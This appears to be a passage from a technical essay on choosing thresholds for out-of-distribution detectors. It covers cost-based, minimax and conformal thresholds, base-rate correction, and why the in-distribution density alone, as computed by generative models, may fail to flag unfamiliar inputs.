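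Bowel cancer screening in England shows this conflict in a task with the same form as OOD detection. A home test measures blood in a stool sample, and people above a threshold go on to further tests, often a colonoscopy. According to NHS England (2026), the threshold is falling from 120 to 80 micrograms of blood per gram, which means 35% more screening colonoscopies a year. About 2 in 100 participants need further tests now, and perhaps 3 in 100 will afterwards, according to Pharmacy Business' *NHS to lower threshold for bowel cancer screening*. In return, the RCGP, the professional body of British family doctors, expects the programme to find 663 more cancers and 2,017 more high-risk polyps.

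Even 80 is a compromise, because the UK National Screening Committee, the official advisory body, considers 20 micrograms optimal. Cancer Research UK reports that the committee recommends moving there gradually, since each reduction puts more demand on colonoscopy and pathology services. Scotland has always used 80, and Wales moved to 80 before England, according to the UK National Screening Committee (2026). It seems unlikely that England's threshold differed from Scotland's because a missed cancer does less harm in England.

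If the costs are known but the base rate is not, one can choose the threshold with the lowest cost in the worst case, called the minimax choice. For a fixed threshold, the expected cost per input is a straight line in $\pi$, running from $c_{\text{fa}}F$ when no inputs are OOD to $c_{\text{miss}}M$ when all of them are. The worst case is the higher end. Moving the threshold lowers one end and raises the other, so the best choice makes them equal:

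$$c_{\text{fa}}\,F = c_{\text{miss}}\,M.$$

When a miss costs 20, this gives a threshold of $x = 0.73$, with 23% false alarms and 1.2% misses. The cost is then about 232 per 1,000 inputs whatever the base rate. This threshold is very cautious, because it is optimal when a third of inputs are OOD. If only 1% are, accepting every input would cost less, at 200 per 1,000.

Even a rough upper limit on $\pi$ helps a lot. If the developer is confident that no more than 5% of inputs are OOD, the worst case is 5%, and the cost formula gives a threshold of 0.95 on the ratio. At that threshold, the cost is at most 130 per 1,000 inputs, and it is 81 if the true OOD share is 1%.

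*Self-Poisoning in Adaptive Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) derives an upper limit on the share of OOD inputs from unlabelled inputs. Half of all in-distribution inputs score below the in-distribution median, while hardly any OOD inputs do if the score is good. If 49.5% of the stream scores below that median, then about 99% of the stream is in-distribution and about 1% is OOD. To allow for chance, the paper's formula adds a margin to the OOD share, which at 95% confidence is 7.7 percentage points for 1,000 inputs and 0.8 for 100,000. The estimated OOD share is too low if many OOD inputs have ordinary scores. The paper's guarantee therefore assumes that fresh in-distribution inputs score enough higher than the training inputs used for comparison to at least cancel this error.

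### Fixing the false-alarm rate with held-out data

A developer who wants at most 5% false alarms can set the threshold without knowing $p_{\text{in}}$, using a sample of in-distribution inputs that played no part in building the detector. With 99 such inputs, the developer scores each one and uses the 95th lowest score as the threshold. A new in-distribution input is equally likely to take any of the 100 possible places among the 99 scores, and 5 of those places are above the threshold, so the detector rejects it with probability 5%.

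For $n$ held-out scores and a false-alarm limit $\alpha$, the threshold is the $k$-th lowest score, where $k$ is $(1-\alpha)(n+1)$ rounded up. A 5% limit requires at least 19 scores. This is a form of conformal calibration, which uses the rank of a new score among old ones to give guarantees that hold for any distribution. It assumes exchangeability, meaning that all orderings of the new input and the held-out ones are equally likely. A new camera or a different group of patients can break this assumption. Reusing the training data for calibration can also break it, so a method described in *Out-of-Distribution Detection on Graphs* (2025) splits its in-distribution data into one part for training and another for calibration.

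The threshold also depends on what counts as one input. *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (2026) studies robots that get a new score at every time step. If each step had a 5% chance of a false alarm, most long tasks would trigger one. The paper calibrates the threshold on the highest score from each successful run, which limits the chance of a false alarm in a whole run.

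The 5% false-alarm rate is an average over all the samples the developer might have drawn. With 99 scores, the detector's true rate is above 5% in 44% of cases. *Score Combining for Contrastive OOD Detection* (2025) uses a stricter threshold that keeps the true rate below the limit with a stated probability. The threshold is calculated from the beta distribution, which describes how the true rate varies from sample to sample. For 90% confidence with 99 scores, the threshold must be the second-highest score, and the average false-alarm rate is only 2%. With 999 scores the average is about 4.1%, because more held-out data allows a less strict threshold.

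Calibrating the threshold to a 5% false-alarm rate doesn't measure the miss rate. A detector that assigns random scores can also be calibrated to 5% false alarms, but it misses 95% of OOD inputs. *The Signal in the Noise* (2026) notes that, with its own method, a poor model of the in-distribution data leads to more misses but doesn't affect the false-alarm rate. The miss rate also depends on which OOD inputs arrive. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (2026) keeps the threshold at 5% false alarms and finds that miss rates differ by 12.7 to 16.4 percentage points across sets of OOD photographs. Chance does not explain these differences, since random subsets of 655 photographs from the same set typically differ by less than 2 points.

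Guaranteeing a miss rate requires labelled examples of what the detector should catch. *Calibrated Alarm Thresholds for Compact Fire and Smoke Detectors* (2026) controls the miss rate of a fire alarm, which is feasible because people know what fires look like and can collect pictures of them. The robot study likewise needs recorded failures to certify its detection rate. Showing with 95% confidence that a detector misses at most 10% of failures takes at least 29 recorded failures, and 29 are enough only if the detector catches all of them. The guarantee covers only the kinds of failure that were recorded.

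Vishwakarma and colleagues collect the labels during use. At first, an expert examines every input. As OOD examples accumulate, the system estimates the miss rate at each possible threshold and begins to accept inputs once the miss rate is below the limit with high confidence. The expert continues to check everything the detector rejects, plus a random fraction of what it accepts. If that fraction is one in ten, each OOD input found among the accepted ones counts ten times in the estimate, to make up for those nobody checked. The main drawback is the waiting period, which in their theorem grows roughly with $1/(\pi\alpha^2)$, where $\alpha$ is now the limit on misses. It is therefore about 20 times as long at a base rate of 1% as at 20%. The theorem also requires the distributions to stay fixed, although Vishwakarma and colleagues simulate changes too and handle them by using only recent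 labels.

### Scores without a calibrated scale

The cost formula gives a threshold on $r$, or on the probability of being OOD, and that threshold can't be used on any other score. In the running example, the raw input $x$ ranks inputs as well as $r$ does, but a developer who applies the threshold of 4.95 to $x$ instead of $r$ misses 97% of OOD inputs. The correct threshold on $x$ is 2.03, which can't be determined from the ranking alone.

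The mistake is harder to notice when the score looks like a probability. Naive Bayes classifiers treat the features of an input as independent, so they count overlapping evidence several times. Their probabilities are usually too close to 0 or 1, but they tend to rank inputs correctly. Elkan recommends keeping such a score and finding its threshold by experiment.

*SecureBank* (2025) sets a threshold for detecting bank fraud. It assumes that a missed fraud costs 50 times as much as a false alarm, tries every score in a labelled validation set as the threshold, and keeps the one with the lowest total cost. The chosen threshold produced 34 false alarms and 13 missed frauds, for a cost of 34 + 13 × 50 = 684. The validation set contained only 98 frauds, and the 13 misses account for 95% of the cost, so replacing a few of the frauds with others could have moved the threshold noticeably. The search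 also requires labelled examples of both classes, which a developer of an OOD detector may not have.

### When the training mix differs from the base rate in use

A detector trained on labelled examples learns the base rate of its training set along with everything else. Training sets often contain equal numbers of both kinds, while OOD inputs may be rare in use. Suppose the detector was trained with a share $\pi_{\text{train}}$ of OOD examples and outputs a probability $q(x)$ that is correct for that mix. The odds $q/(1-q)$ equal $r(x)$ times the training odds, so we can recover the ratio by dividing:

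$$r(x) = \frac{q(x)}{1-q(x)}\cdot\frac{1-\pi_{\text{train}}}{\pi_{\text{train}}}.$$

The developer can compare this with the cost threshold, or multiply it by $\pi/(1-\pi)$ to get the odds for the actual stream. Elkan proves an equivalent formula, which assumes that only the shares of in-distribution and OOD inputs have changed since training, not the distribution within each group.

For example, a detector trained on equal numbers of in-distribution and OOD inputs might give an input a 90% probability of being OOD, which implies a density ratio of 9. If 1% of inputs are OOD in use, the true probability is 8.3%. The detector should still reject the input if a miss is 20 times as bad as a false alarm, but not if the two errors are equally bad.

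Skipping the correction can lead to a higher total cost than using no detector. Suppose that a miss costs 20 and the developer applies the cutoff of 1/21 directly to the output of this balanced detector. The detector then rejects everything above $x = 0.50$, with 31% false alarms, and the total cost is 306 per 1,000 inputs, compared with 54 for the corrected detector and 200 for no detector. Elkan found that trying to build the right threshold into the model by changing the mix of training examples has little effect on standard Bayesian and decision-tree methods. He recommends training on the data as they are and adjusting the decision afterwards.

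The same problem affects costs measured on a test set. Guha Roy and colleagues assigned a cost of 1 to giving an unseen skin condition a familiar name and 0.5 to abstaining on a familiar one. They call these figures qualitative approximations, and a dermatologist checked them. The total cost, which also included wrong labels on familiar conditions, was lowest when the detector caught 92% of unseen conditions. But unseen conditions made up 44% of the test cases, compared with about 20% of the original data. If we count only the detector's two errors, the formula gives a threshold of 0.64 on the ratio for the test set and 2 for the original mix. The best setting in a clinic would therefore probably catch fewer than 92% of unseen conditions and send fewer patients to a clinician unnecessarily.

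### Rejection rates in internet traffic

Meiri, Dubin and colleagues (*Out-Of-Distribution Is Not Magic*, 2025) tested how much the threshold matters for classifiers of internet traffic, which regularly receive traffic from applications that did not exist when they were trained. They tested a classifier that separated malware from harmless traffic on a different malware collection, and one that recognised eight kinds of harmless traffic on unfamiliar applications. They compared the confidence-based score ODIN with GradBP, which measures how strongly an input would change the network if training continued, and varied the rejection rate (the share of all inputs that the detector rejects).

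| False alarms / misses | 10% rejected | 30% rejected | 50% rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malware, ODIN | 3% / 69% | 18% / 34% | 41% / 25% |
| Malware, GradBP | 3% / 70% | 12% / 18% | 33% / 2% |
| Applications, ODIN | 7% / 79% | 20% / 30% | 39% / 8% |
| Applications, GradBP | 7% / 80% | 22% / 41% | 41% / 16% |

At a rejection rate of 10% the two methods are almost identical. At higher rates GradBP is clearly better on malware and ODIN is clearly better on applications. The customary 5% false-alarm rate is close to the first column, so a comparison at that setting would probably have found little difference between the methods. Meiri and colleagues criticise the 95% convention as unsuitable for some uses, and note that the ODIN and GradBP papers don't explain how the choice of threshold affects the rejection rate. Their own abstract is a little optimistic about the benefits, because it mentions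 a rise of less than 10% in false alarms when the rejection rate goes from 10% to 30%, which is true only of GradBP on malware. In the other three rows the rise is 13 to 15 percentage points.

They also tested a classifier with an extra output for unknown traffic. On malware it had 2% false alarms and 14% misses, while both scores missed far more at a similar false-alarm rate. But its training data included samples from the same collection as the test's unknown traffic, an advantage a deployed detector would rarely have.

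The study does not assign costs to the errors, but its figures allow a rough estimate of when rejecting more inputs is worthwhile. The rejection rates imply that about 26% of the inputs in the malware test were OOD. Changing GradBP's threshold to reject 50% of inputs instead of 30% raises the false alarm rate by 21 percentage points and lowers the miss rate by 16. At that base rate, the change is worthwhile if a miss is more than about 4 times as bad as a false alarm. On a network where only 1% of traffic is OOD, the same change is worthwhile only if a miss is more than 130 times as bad.

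## What a detector assumes when it uses only the in-distribution density

Computing the density ratio $r(x)$ requires two densities, but a developer usually has samples only from $p_{\text{in}}$. Many detectors therefore reject inputs where $p_{\text{in}}$ is low without using $p_{\text{out}}$, because an input unlike the training data should be improbable under the distribution that produced that data. This rule is optimal only for some choices of $p_{\text{out}}$, so a detector that never computes $p_{\text{out}}$ still depends on an assumption about it. Valdenegro-Toro calls density estimation, which means learning $p_{\text{in}}$ from the training data, the best possible OOD detection method in theory, but this too is true only for those choices of $p_{\text{out}}$.

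### A uniform density for OOD inputs

Suppose OOD inputs are spread evenly, so that $p_{\text{out}}$ has the same value $c$ at every possible input. The ratio is then $r(x) = c/p_{\text{in}}(x)$, which is highest where $p_{\text{in}}$ is lowest, and the cost formula becomes

$$\text{reject when}\quad p_{\text{in}}(x) < c\cdot\frac{c_{\text{miss}}\,\pi}{c_{\text{fa}}\,(1-\pi)}.$$

Bishop considered this case in 1994 when he suggested a constant $p_{\text{out}}$. Järve and colleagues add that $p_{\text{in}}$ then also gives the highest possible AUROC, because it ranks inputs exactly as the ratio does.

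For example, let in-distribution inputs follow $N(0,1)$ and OOD inputs be uniform between −10 and 10, so that $c = 0.05$. If the two kinds of input are equally common and the two errors equally serious, the detector should reject inputs where $p_{\text{in}}$ is below 0.05, which are those more than 2.04 from zero. It then rejects 4.2% of in-distribution inputs and accepts 20% of OOD inputs. The uniform range must be finite because a constant density on an infinite line cannot have a total area of 1. Widening the range to ±100 moves the cutoff to 2.96 but doesn't change how the detector ranks inputs.

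With a uniform $p_{\text{out}}$, the miss rate is the accepted region's share of the total volume. The best detector with 5% false alarms therefore accepts the smallest region that contains 95% of in-distribution inputs. *Learning Minimum Volume Sets and Anomaly Detectors from KNN Graphs* (2016) also uses a uniform density for anomalies to connect the most powerful test to regions of high density.

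*A Unifying Review of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection* (2020) calls the uniform distribution a "default uninformative prior" and notes that authors often leave it unstated. Its examples are kernel density estimation, which places a small bump of probability on each training point and adds up the bumps, and the one-class support vector machine, which draws a boundary around the training data.

*FLatS* (Lin and Gu, 2023) shows that two popular distance scores make the same assumption. The Mahalanobis score is the squared distance from an input's features to the nearest class average, adjusted for how the features vary together. If every class follows a normal distribution with the same covariance, a larger distance means a lower density under the input's most likely class. The KNN score is the distance from the input to the $k$-th nearest of $n$ training inputs. About $k/n$ of the probability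 lies within that distance of the input, so the density there is roughly $k/n$ divided by the volume of a ball with that radius. A larger distance again means a lower density. Neither score uses any information about $p_{\text{out}}$.

### Uniform noise as the assumed enemy

Bitterwolf and colleagues prove that ranking inputs by $p_{\text{in}}$ is equivalent to ranking them with an ideal classifier that separates in-distribution inputs from uniform noise. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, uniform noise has density 1 everywhere, and Bayes' theorem gives

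$$P(\text{in}\mid x) = \frac{p_{\text{in}}(x)}{p_{\text{in}}(x) + \lambda}, \qquad \lambda = \frac{\pi}{1-\pi}.$$

This rises with $p_{\text{in}}$ for every positive $\lambda$, so the two rankings agree.

Uniform noise looks like static on an untuned television, and a camera is very unlikely to produce it. *Approximations to the Fisher Information Metric of Deep Generative Models* (Dauncey, Holmes and colleagues, 2024) illustrates how much it differs from real images, using a set of simple images that includes every handwritten digit in the standard MNIST dataset. Uniform noise has a $10^{-116}$ chance of falling into that set.

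Bitterwolf and colleagues trained a classifier to separate the small everyday photographs of CIFAR-10 from uniform noise. Its loss was almost zero after a few passes over the data. Its AUROC was 100% against noise, but across seven other OOD sets it averaged 46%, slightly worse than guessing, and ranged from 35% on classrooms to 71% on house numbers. Bitterwolf and colleagues attribute the variation to chance, because uniform noise almost never includes anything like a real photograph for the classifier to learn from. Their lemma is about the ideal classifier, so this result doesn't refute density scores in principle, but it does suggest that the uniform assumption gives a network very little guidance about realistic OOD images.

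### The general condition

A uniform $p_{\text{out}}$ is sufficient but not necessary. Järve and colleagues give the general condition, which is that the ratio must be a decreasing function of $p_{\text{in}}$:

$$r(x) = g\big(p_{\text{in}}(x)\big), \quad\text{or equivalently}\quad p_{\text{out}}(x) = p_{\text{in}}(x)\,g\big(p_{\text{in}}(x)\big).$$

Any two inputs with the same $p_{\text{in}}$ must therefore also have the same $p_{\text{out}}$. Here are four cases in which $p_{\text{in}}$ is $N(0,1)$:

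| OOD distribution | Ratio | Is rejecting low $p_{\text{in}}$ optimal? |
|---|---|---|
| $N(0,2^2)$ | $\tfrac12 e^{3x^2/8}$ | yes |
| half $N(3,1)$, half $N(-3,1)$ | $\tfrac12 e^{-4.5}(e^{3x}+e^{-3x})$ | yes |
| $N(3,1)$ | $e^{3x-4.5}$ | no, the ratio is high on one side only |
| $N(0,0.1^2)$ | $10\,e^{-49.5x^2}$ | no, the order is exactly reversed |

If in-distribution inputs come from $N(0,1)$ and OOD inputs from $N(3,1)$, the points 2 and −2 have the same $p_{\text{in}}$, but their density ratios $p_{\text{out}}/p_{\text{in}}$ are 4.5 and 0.00003. At 5% false alarms, a detector that uses only $p_{\text{in}}$ rejects everything beyond 1.96 on either side and misses 15% of OOD inputs, compared with 8.8% for the optimal test. But it also catches 85% of inputs from $N(-3,1)$, nearly all of which the optimal test for $N(3,1)$ would accept. Rejecting low-density inputs is therefore a reasonable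 hedge for someone who expects OOD inputs to lie far from the training data but doesn't know in which direction.

The hedge fails in the last row, which is Lin and Gu's counterexample. The OOD inputs are tightly packed around zero, like readings from a faulty sensor that always reports something close to the average. Both the in-distribution density and the ratio are highest at zero, where the ratio is 10. At $x = 1$ the ratio is about $3\times10^{-21}$. At 5% false alarms, a detector that rejects low density misses practically every OOD input, and its AUROC is 0.06. The optimal test rejects inputs within 0.063 of zero and catches 47% of OOD inputs. Both detectors use the exact $p_{\text{in}}$, so a better estimate of it would not help.

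Valdenegro-Toro argues for density estimation on the grounds that inputs outside the training set have zero density. If $p_{\text{in}}$ is zero wherever OOD inputs occur, the general condition holds whatever the shape of $p_{\text{out}}$, because the ratio is 0 for all in-distribution inputs and infinite for all OOD ones. That assumption might suit chest radiographs among photographs of retinas, but it is a poor fit for an unfamiliar skin disease that can look just like eczema. Where the distributions overlap, density estimation is optimal in theory only if the ratio falls as $p_{\text{in}}$ rises, and we can't determine whether it does from samples of $p_{\text{in}}$.

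### Densities depend on coordinates

A distribution that is uniform in one set of coordinates is usually not uniform in another. Le Lan and Dinh (2021), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, build an argument on this fact:

1. With unlimited data, a detector's verdict on an input should not depend on the coordinates that describe the input.
2. A change of coordinates changes the density, by a factor that can differ from one input to the next.
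3. Some change of coordinates makes any density uniform.
4. Therefore even a perfect $p_{\text{in}}$ does not by itself determine which inputs are anomalous.

The argument for invariance is that an input is only a record of some underlying object. A mole is the same mole whether we record its diameter or its area, and we can calculate either number from the other. Le Lan and Dinh compare this with classification, where unlimited data should lead to the same labels in any coordinates.

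The change in density follows from calculus. If an invertible function $f$ turns $x$ into new coordinates $z = f(x)$, then

$$p_Z\big(f(x)\big) = \frac{p_X(x)}{|J(x)|},$$

where the Jacobian factor $|J(x)|$ is the amount by which $f$ stretches volume near $x$. Stretching a region spreads the same probability over more space, so the density there falls.

If the diameters $d$ of moles are spread evenly between 0 and 0.5 centimetres, the density of their area, $\pi d^2/4$, is $4/(\pi d)$, and the density of the logarithm of the diameter is $2d$. Here $\pi$ is the circle constant, not the base rate.

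| What we record | Density at 0.1 cm | Density at 0.4 cm | Moles rejected first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diameter | 2 | 2 | none in particular |
| Area | 12.7 | 3.2 | the largest |
| Logarithm of diameter | 0.2 | 0.8 | the smallest |

Given the same information about the same moles, and at 5% false alarms, a detector that uses the density of the area rejects moles wider than 0.475 centimetres, while one that uses the density of the logarithm rejects moles narrower than 0.025 centimetres.

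The effect on real images is large. Dauncey and colleagues converted 20 CIFAR-10 photographs from red, green and blue values to hue, saturation and brightness. The logarithm of the density changed by between 0.18 and 1.76 bits for each of the 3,072 numbers in a photograph. The difference between those extremes is 1.58 bits per number, so the relative density of the two photographs changed by a factor of about $2^{4850}$. That difference is larger than the average gap of 1.07 bits per number between CIFAR-10 and a set of house-number photographs under one well-known model.

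We can make the density of a single number uniform by replacing each value with its percentile. With several numbers, we replace the first with its percentile, the second with its percentile among inputs that share the same first value, and so on. This works for any density that is positive throughout a convex region. In the new coordinates every input has density 1, so a detector that rejects low-density inputs cannot rank one input above another. Le Lan and Dinh also prove that stretching a single coordinate can give inputs almost any densities, including ones that reverse their original ranking.

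They assume that $p_{\text{in}}$ is positive everywhere, which excludes the case where in-distribution and OOD inputs never overlap. They defend this assumption by arguing that adding even slight Gaussian noise to images makes the density positive throughout pixel space.

The problem can arise without unusual coordinates. In one of Le Lan and Dinh's examples, almost all the pixels of an image are shades of black, about one in a thousand is white, and about one in ten thousand is a particular dark grey. Most people would pick out the white pixels as anomalies. But the black pixels cover a range of colours a thousand times larger than the white pixels do, so the two groups have the same density. A detector that used the exact density would reject only the dark grey pixels.

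### Why the ratio does not change

The density ratio avoids this problem because a change of coordinates divides both densities by the same Jacobian factor:

$$\frac{p_{\text{out}}(x)/|J(x)|}{p_{\text{in}}(x)/|J(x)|} = \frac{p_{\text{out}}(x)}{p_{\text{in}}(x)} = r(x).$$

If OOD moles have diameters between 0.4 and 0.9 centimetres, a mole with a diameter of 0.45 centimetres has a density of 2 under both distributions, so the ratio is 1. If we record area instead of diameter, both densities become 2.8 and the ratio is still 1.

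Rejecting inputs with low density in particular coordinates is optimal when OOD inputs are uniform in those coordinates, so choosing coordinates for a density detector amounts to choosing $p_{\text{out}}$. For example, if OOD moles are uniform in area, their density over diameters is proportional to $d$, and large diameters are more common than small ones. If they are uniform in the logarithm of diameter, that density is proportional to $1/d$, and small diameters are more common.

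Le Lan and Dinh acknowledge that using a ratio requires an explicit guess about $p_{\text{out}}$. The method for making this guess can itself depend on the coordinates. Dauncey and colleagues give the example of a method that builds its second distribution by replacing random pixels with uniformly distributed values. The ratio between the two distributions is invariant, but "uniformly distributed" would describe a different distribution if the images were stored in another colour system.

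Dauncey and colleagues propose a score that doesn't require a second distribution. It uses the gradient of the log density to measure how strongly an input would change the parameters of a density model. A change of coordinates multiplies the density by a Jacobian factor, which the logarithm turns into a separate term. That term doesn't contain the parameters, so it disappears from the gradient and leaves the score unchanged. This invariance doesn't make the score optimal, because the optimal ranking depends on $p_{\text{out}}$.

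### Can a good representation justify the assumption?

Invariance is the premise most open to challenge. People choose how to represent inputs for good reasons, and a network that places similar objects close together contains knowledge about images. Ding, Aleksandrauskas and colleagues (2025) take this position in *Revisiting Likelihood-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection by Modeling Representations*. They argue that the trouble lies in pixels, where images group by colour and texture more than by content, and that density is not an inherently flawed score.

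Le Lan and Dinh accept that representations carry useful knowledge, but think the influence of that knowledge should vanish as the amount of data grows without limit. This is plausible for classification, because enough labelled examples determine the right answer. The analogy with OOD detection seems weak, because a detector that sees only in-distribution inputs never learns where OOD inputs lie, however many examples it gets. Its prior assumptions therefore remain important.

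Invariance to changes of coordinates is too strict a requirement for a detector that uses only $p_{\text{in}}$. Le Lan and Dinh prove that in two or more dimensions, a change of coordinates can swap any two inputs while leaving $p_{\text{in}}$ unchanged. If the density is uniform, for example, one can rotate a disc half a turn about the midpoint between the two inputs, with the rotation angle shrinking to zero at the edge. An invariant detector must therefore classify both inputs the same way. This holds for every pair, so the detector must accept everything or reject everything. A useful detector needs further information, which the choice of representation can legitimately supply.

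But anyone who gives this reply concedes Le Lan and Dinh's conclusion that $p_{\text{in}}$ alone is not enough, and still needs a way to find a suitable representation. Järve and colleagues suspect that some transformation can always make OOD inputs uniform. The percentile construction does this for any $p_{\text{out}}$ that is positive throughout a convex region, but it requires knowing $p_{\text{out}}$, and a developer who knew $p_{\text{out}}$ could use the ratio directly.

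How well a density detects OOD inputs can depend heavily on the representation. Ding and colleagues took ImageNet photographs as in-distribution and passed them through three encoders, networks that each turn an image into a list of 768 features. All three were trained without labels. They estimated the density of the features with a diffusion model, a generative model that learns to remove noise. The average AUROC on four OOD sets was 93% with the encoder DINOv2, 87% with DINO and 64% with MAE. For photographs of plants and animals from the iNaturalist collection, the AUROC was 99% with DINOv2 and 41% with MAE.

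DINOv2 had the advantage of a much larger training set, but DINO and MAE both trained on ImageNet, so the difference between those two comes from their training methods. The KNN score gave almost the same averages as the diffusion model, at 93%, 87% and 67%, so the choice of encoder mattered far more than the choice between these two ways of estimating density.

Järve and colleagues ran a similar test with features from image classifiers. With CIFAR-10 as in-distribution and CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 other classes, as OOD, the density score had an AUROC of 0.869. With the roles reversed, it was 0.731. The exact density ratio, computed on the same features in both directions, would have the same AUROC each way, because swapping the datasets only inverts the ratio. Here each direction used features from a classifier trained on its own in-distribution data, which may explain part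 of the gap. Järve and colleagues also suspect that the density model for CIFAR-100 fitted its training data too closely.

They compared their density score with leading detectors that used the same classifiers. The table gives the average AUROC in percent for near and far OOD sets. MLS uses the classifier's highest raw output, and the detector in the last row fits a single normal distribution to the features, treating them as independent.

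| Score (near / far) | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion density | 87.3 / 91.7 | 76.2 / 79.4 | 52.2 / 63.8 |
| KNN | 90.6 / 93.0 | 80.2 / 82.4 | 81.6 / 93.2 |
| MLS | 87.5 / 91.1 | 81.1 / 79.7 | 82.9 / 91.1 |
| Single normal distribution | 69.2 / 75.4 | 70.5 / 67.2 | 70.9 / 77.2 |

Järve and colleagues conclude that densities in feature space are mostly comparable to the leading methods. That is fair for CIFAR-10 and for far OOD inputs on CIFAR-100, but on ImageNet-200 the diffusion model's density score is close to chance for near OOD inputs. The diffusion model has probably estimated $p_{\text{in}}$ badly there, since even the single normal distribution beats it. Järve and colleagues suspect that it was too small or poorly trained for 200 classes. A bad assumption about $p_{\text{out}}$ is probably not the main cause, because KNN does well with nearly the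 same assumption, apart from rescaling all feature vectors to the same length.

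## Why the in-distribution density is hard to learn

The training data are samples from $p_{\text{in}}$, but learning the density from them is still hard. The number of samples needed for an accurate estimate can grow exponentially with the dimension of the inputs, and images have thousands of dimensions. To detect OOD inputs, the estimate must also be accurate in the regions where they fall, which usually contain few training samples.

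### The curse of dimensionality

A histogram with 10 bins per axis has 10 cells in one dimension and 10 billion in ten, so a dataset of ordinary size leaves nearly all cells empty. Kernel density estimation uses nearby points to fill the gaps, but in high dimensions hardly any points are near each other.

Statisticians know how well any method can do if it assumes only that the density is smooth. Let $n$ be the number of samples, $d$ the dimension and $s$ the smoothness, which is roughly the number of derivatives that the density has. For the hardest density of that smoothness, the squared error of the best method shrinks in proportion to

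$$n^{-2s/(2s+d)}.$$

*Breaking the curse of dimensionality in structured density estimation* (2024) traces this rate to work by Stone in the early 1980s. For $s = 2$ it becomes $n^{-4/(4+d)}$, the case with which McDonald (2017), in *Minimax density estimation for growing dimension*, illustrates the problem. If we ignore constants, a squared error of 0.01 requires

$$n = 10^{\,2+d/2}$$

samples. That is about 300 in one dimension and $10^7$ in ten. A CIFAR image has 3,072 dimensions and would require $10^{1538}$. By comparison, if the density followed a known formula with a few thousand unknown numbers, the error would be about $d/n$, and some 300,000 images would be enough.

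McDonald shows that the constants also grow with the dimension, so the estimate becomes accurate only if the dimension grows slightly more slowly than the logarithm of the sample size. A smoother density is easier to estimate, but the density of CIFAR images would need 1,536 derivatives to bring the exponent down to $-1/2$.

### Why learning is possible at all

The rate describes the worst case, and real images are far more regular. One kind of regularity is low intrinsic dimension. Each photograph of a cup on a turntable contains thousands of numbers, but if only the angle changes, the photographs all lie on a one-dimensional curve. *Introduction to Machine Learning* (2024), a textbook, gives this as a common reason why seemingly high-dimensional data can be simple. *Diffusion Models are Minimax Optimal Distribution Estimators* (2023) proves that when the data lie on a flat subspace, a diffusion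 model's learning rate depends on the dimension of the subspace instead of the number of pixels. *Minimax Rate of Distribution Estimation on Unknown Submanifold under Adversarial Losses* (2022) gives a similar result for curved surfaces, provided that the density is smooth and the surface is regular.

Another kind is local dependence. If each pixel depends directly on only a few others, a model can learn many small relationships instead of one large one. In the simplest case, where the dependencies form a tree, *Breaking the curse of dimensionality in structured density estimation* cites an error rate of $n^{-1/4}$ at any given point, regardless of dimension. Reaching a squared error of 0.01 then takes about 10,000 samples.

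There is good evidence that image densities are learnable in some sense. Guth, Kadkhodaie and Simoncelli (2025), in *Learning normalized image densities via dual score matching*, split a collection of 64-by-64-pixel photographs in half, trained a separate density model on images from each half, and compared the densities that the two models gave to the same images. The models disagreed widely with 100 training images each and agreed almost perfectly with 100,000 each. The worst-case formula puts the number of training images needed at about $10^{2050}$.

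The reason for this success is still unclear. Guth and colleagues also measured the dimension of the neighbourhood around each image, which varied greatly between images and was too high overall to explain how the models avoid the curse of dimensionality. They also point out that two models can agree and both be wrong. Moreover, they compared the models only on images from the training collection, and agreement on those images doesn't imply agreement on OOD inputs.

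### Rare regions

CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images. A region with in-distribution probability $q$ contains none of them with probability

$$(1-q)^{50{,}000} \approx e^{-50{,}000\,q}.$$

If 50,000 training images are drawn independently, the chance that none of them falls in a given region is 5% when the region has probability 6 in 100,000, 61% when it has probability 1 in 100,000, and 95% when it has probability 1 in a million. A developer who finds no training images in a region can therefore conclude with 95% confidence only that its probability is below about 6 in 100,000.

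Even a very low upper limit on a region's probability does not guarantee a low density, which is what a detector compares, because density is probability divided by volume. A region with a millionth of the total probability has an above-average density if it has less than a millionth of the total volume. Volumes can differ enormously in high dimensions. Halving a region's width in each of 3,072 directions divides its volume by about $10^{925}$. The training data are therefore compatible with almost any density in a region without training data, and the density a model assigns there depends on its design.

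With $N(0,1)$ as the in-distribution density, we expect fewer than two of 50,000 samples to fall above 4, but 16% of OOD inputs from $N(3,1)$ fall there. The shortage of samples causes no trouble in one dimension, because we can extend the bell curve into its tail, but for images there is no obvious curve to extend. In an example from Guth and colleagues, the data came from a 1,000-dimensional mixture of two normal distributions with the same centre but different spreads. A standard training method learned the slope of the log density accurately where there were samples, but not in the empty space between the two groups, so it got the relative density of the groups wrong. Training on copies of the data with many levels of added noise solved the problem in this example, because the noisy copies fill that space.

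### How generative models compute a density

In this literature, the density that a trained model assigns to an input $x$ is usually called the input's likelihood. I write it as $p_\theta(x)$, where $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters.

A normalizing flow is an invertible network $f$ that turns an image into coordinates $z = f(x)$ with a standard normal distribution. The change-of-coordinates rule then gives the density of the image:

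$$\log p_\theta(x) = \log p_Z\big(f(x)\big) + \log |J(x)|,$$

where $|J(x)|$ is again the Jacobian factor of $f$.

An autoregressive model assigns a probability to each pixel value given the ones before it, and the product of these probabilities is the probability of the whole image.

By learning to remove noise, a diffusion model learns the slope of the log density at each noise level. One can use these slopes to construct a smooth path from an image to pure noise, whose density is known. Adding up how much volume expands along the path gives the density of the image, much as in a flow. This is slow with a standard diffusion model. Guth and colleagues report that it takes more than three hours for 50,000 images on one graphics processor, compared with 12 seconds for their own network, which outputs the density directly.

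All three kinds of model train only on in-distribution images, by maximising the likelihood of those images or something close to it. Papers usually report the result in bits per dimension, which is $-\log_2 p_\theta(x)$ divided by the number of values in the image, so fewer bits mean a higher likelihood.

### House numbers and the 2018 result

Until 2018, many researchers expected such models to be good detectors. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) trained a flow called Glow on CIFAR-10, which contains photographs of animals and vehicles, and tested it on photographs of house numbers from the SVHN dataset. Held-out CIFAR-10 images averaged 3.46 bits per dimension and the house numbers 2.39, so the model gave the house numbers a higher likelihood on average. Over the 3,072 values in an image, the gap is about 3,300 bits, or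 a density about $2^{3300}$ times as high.

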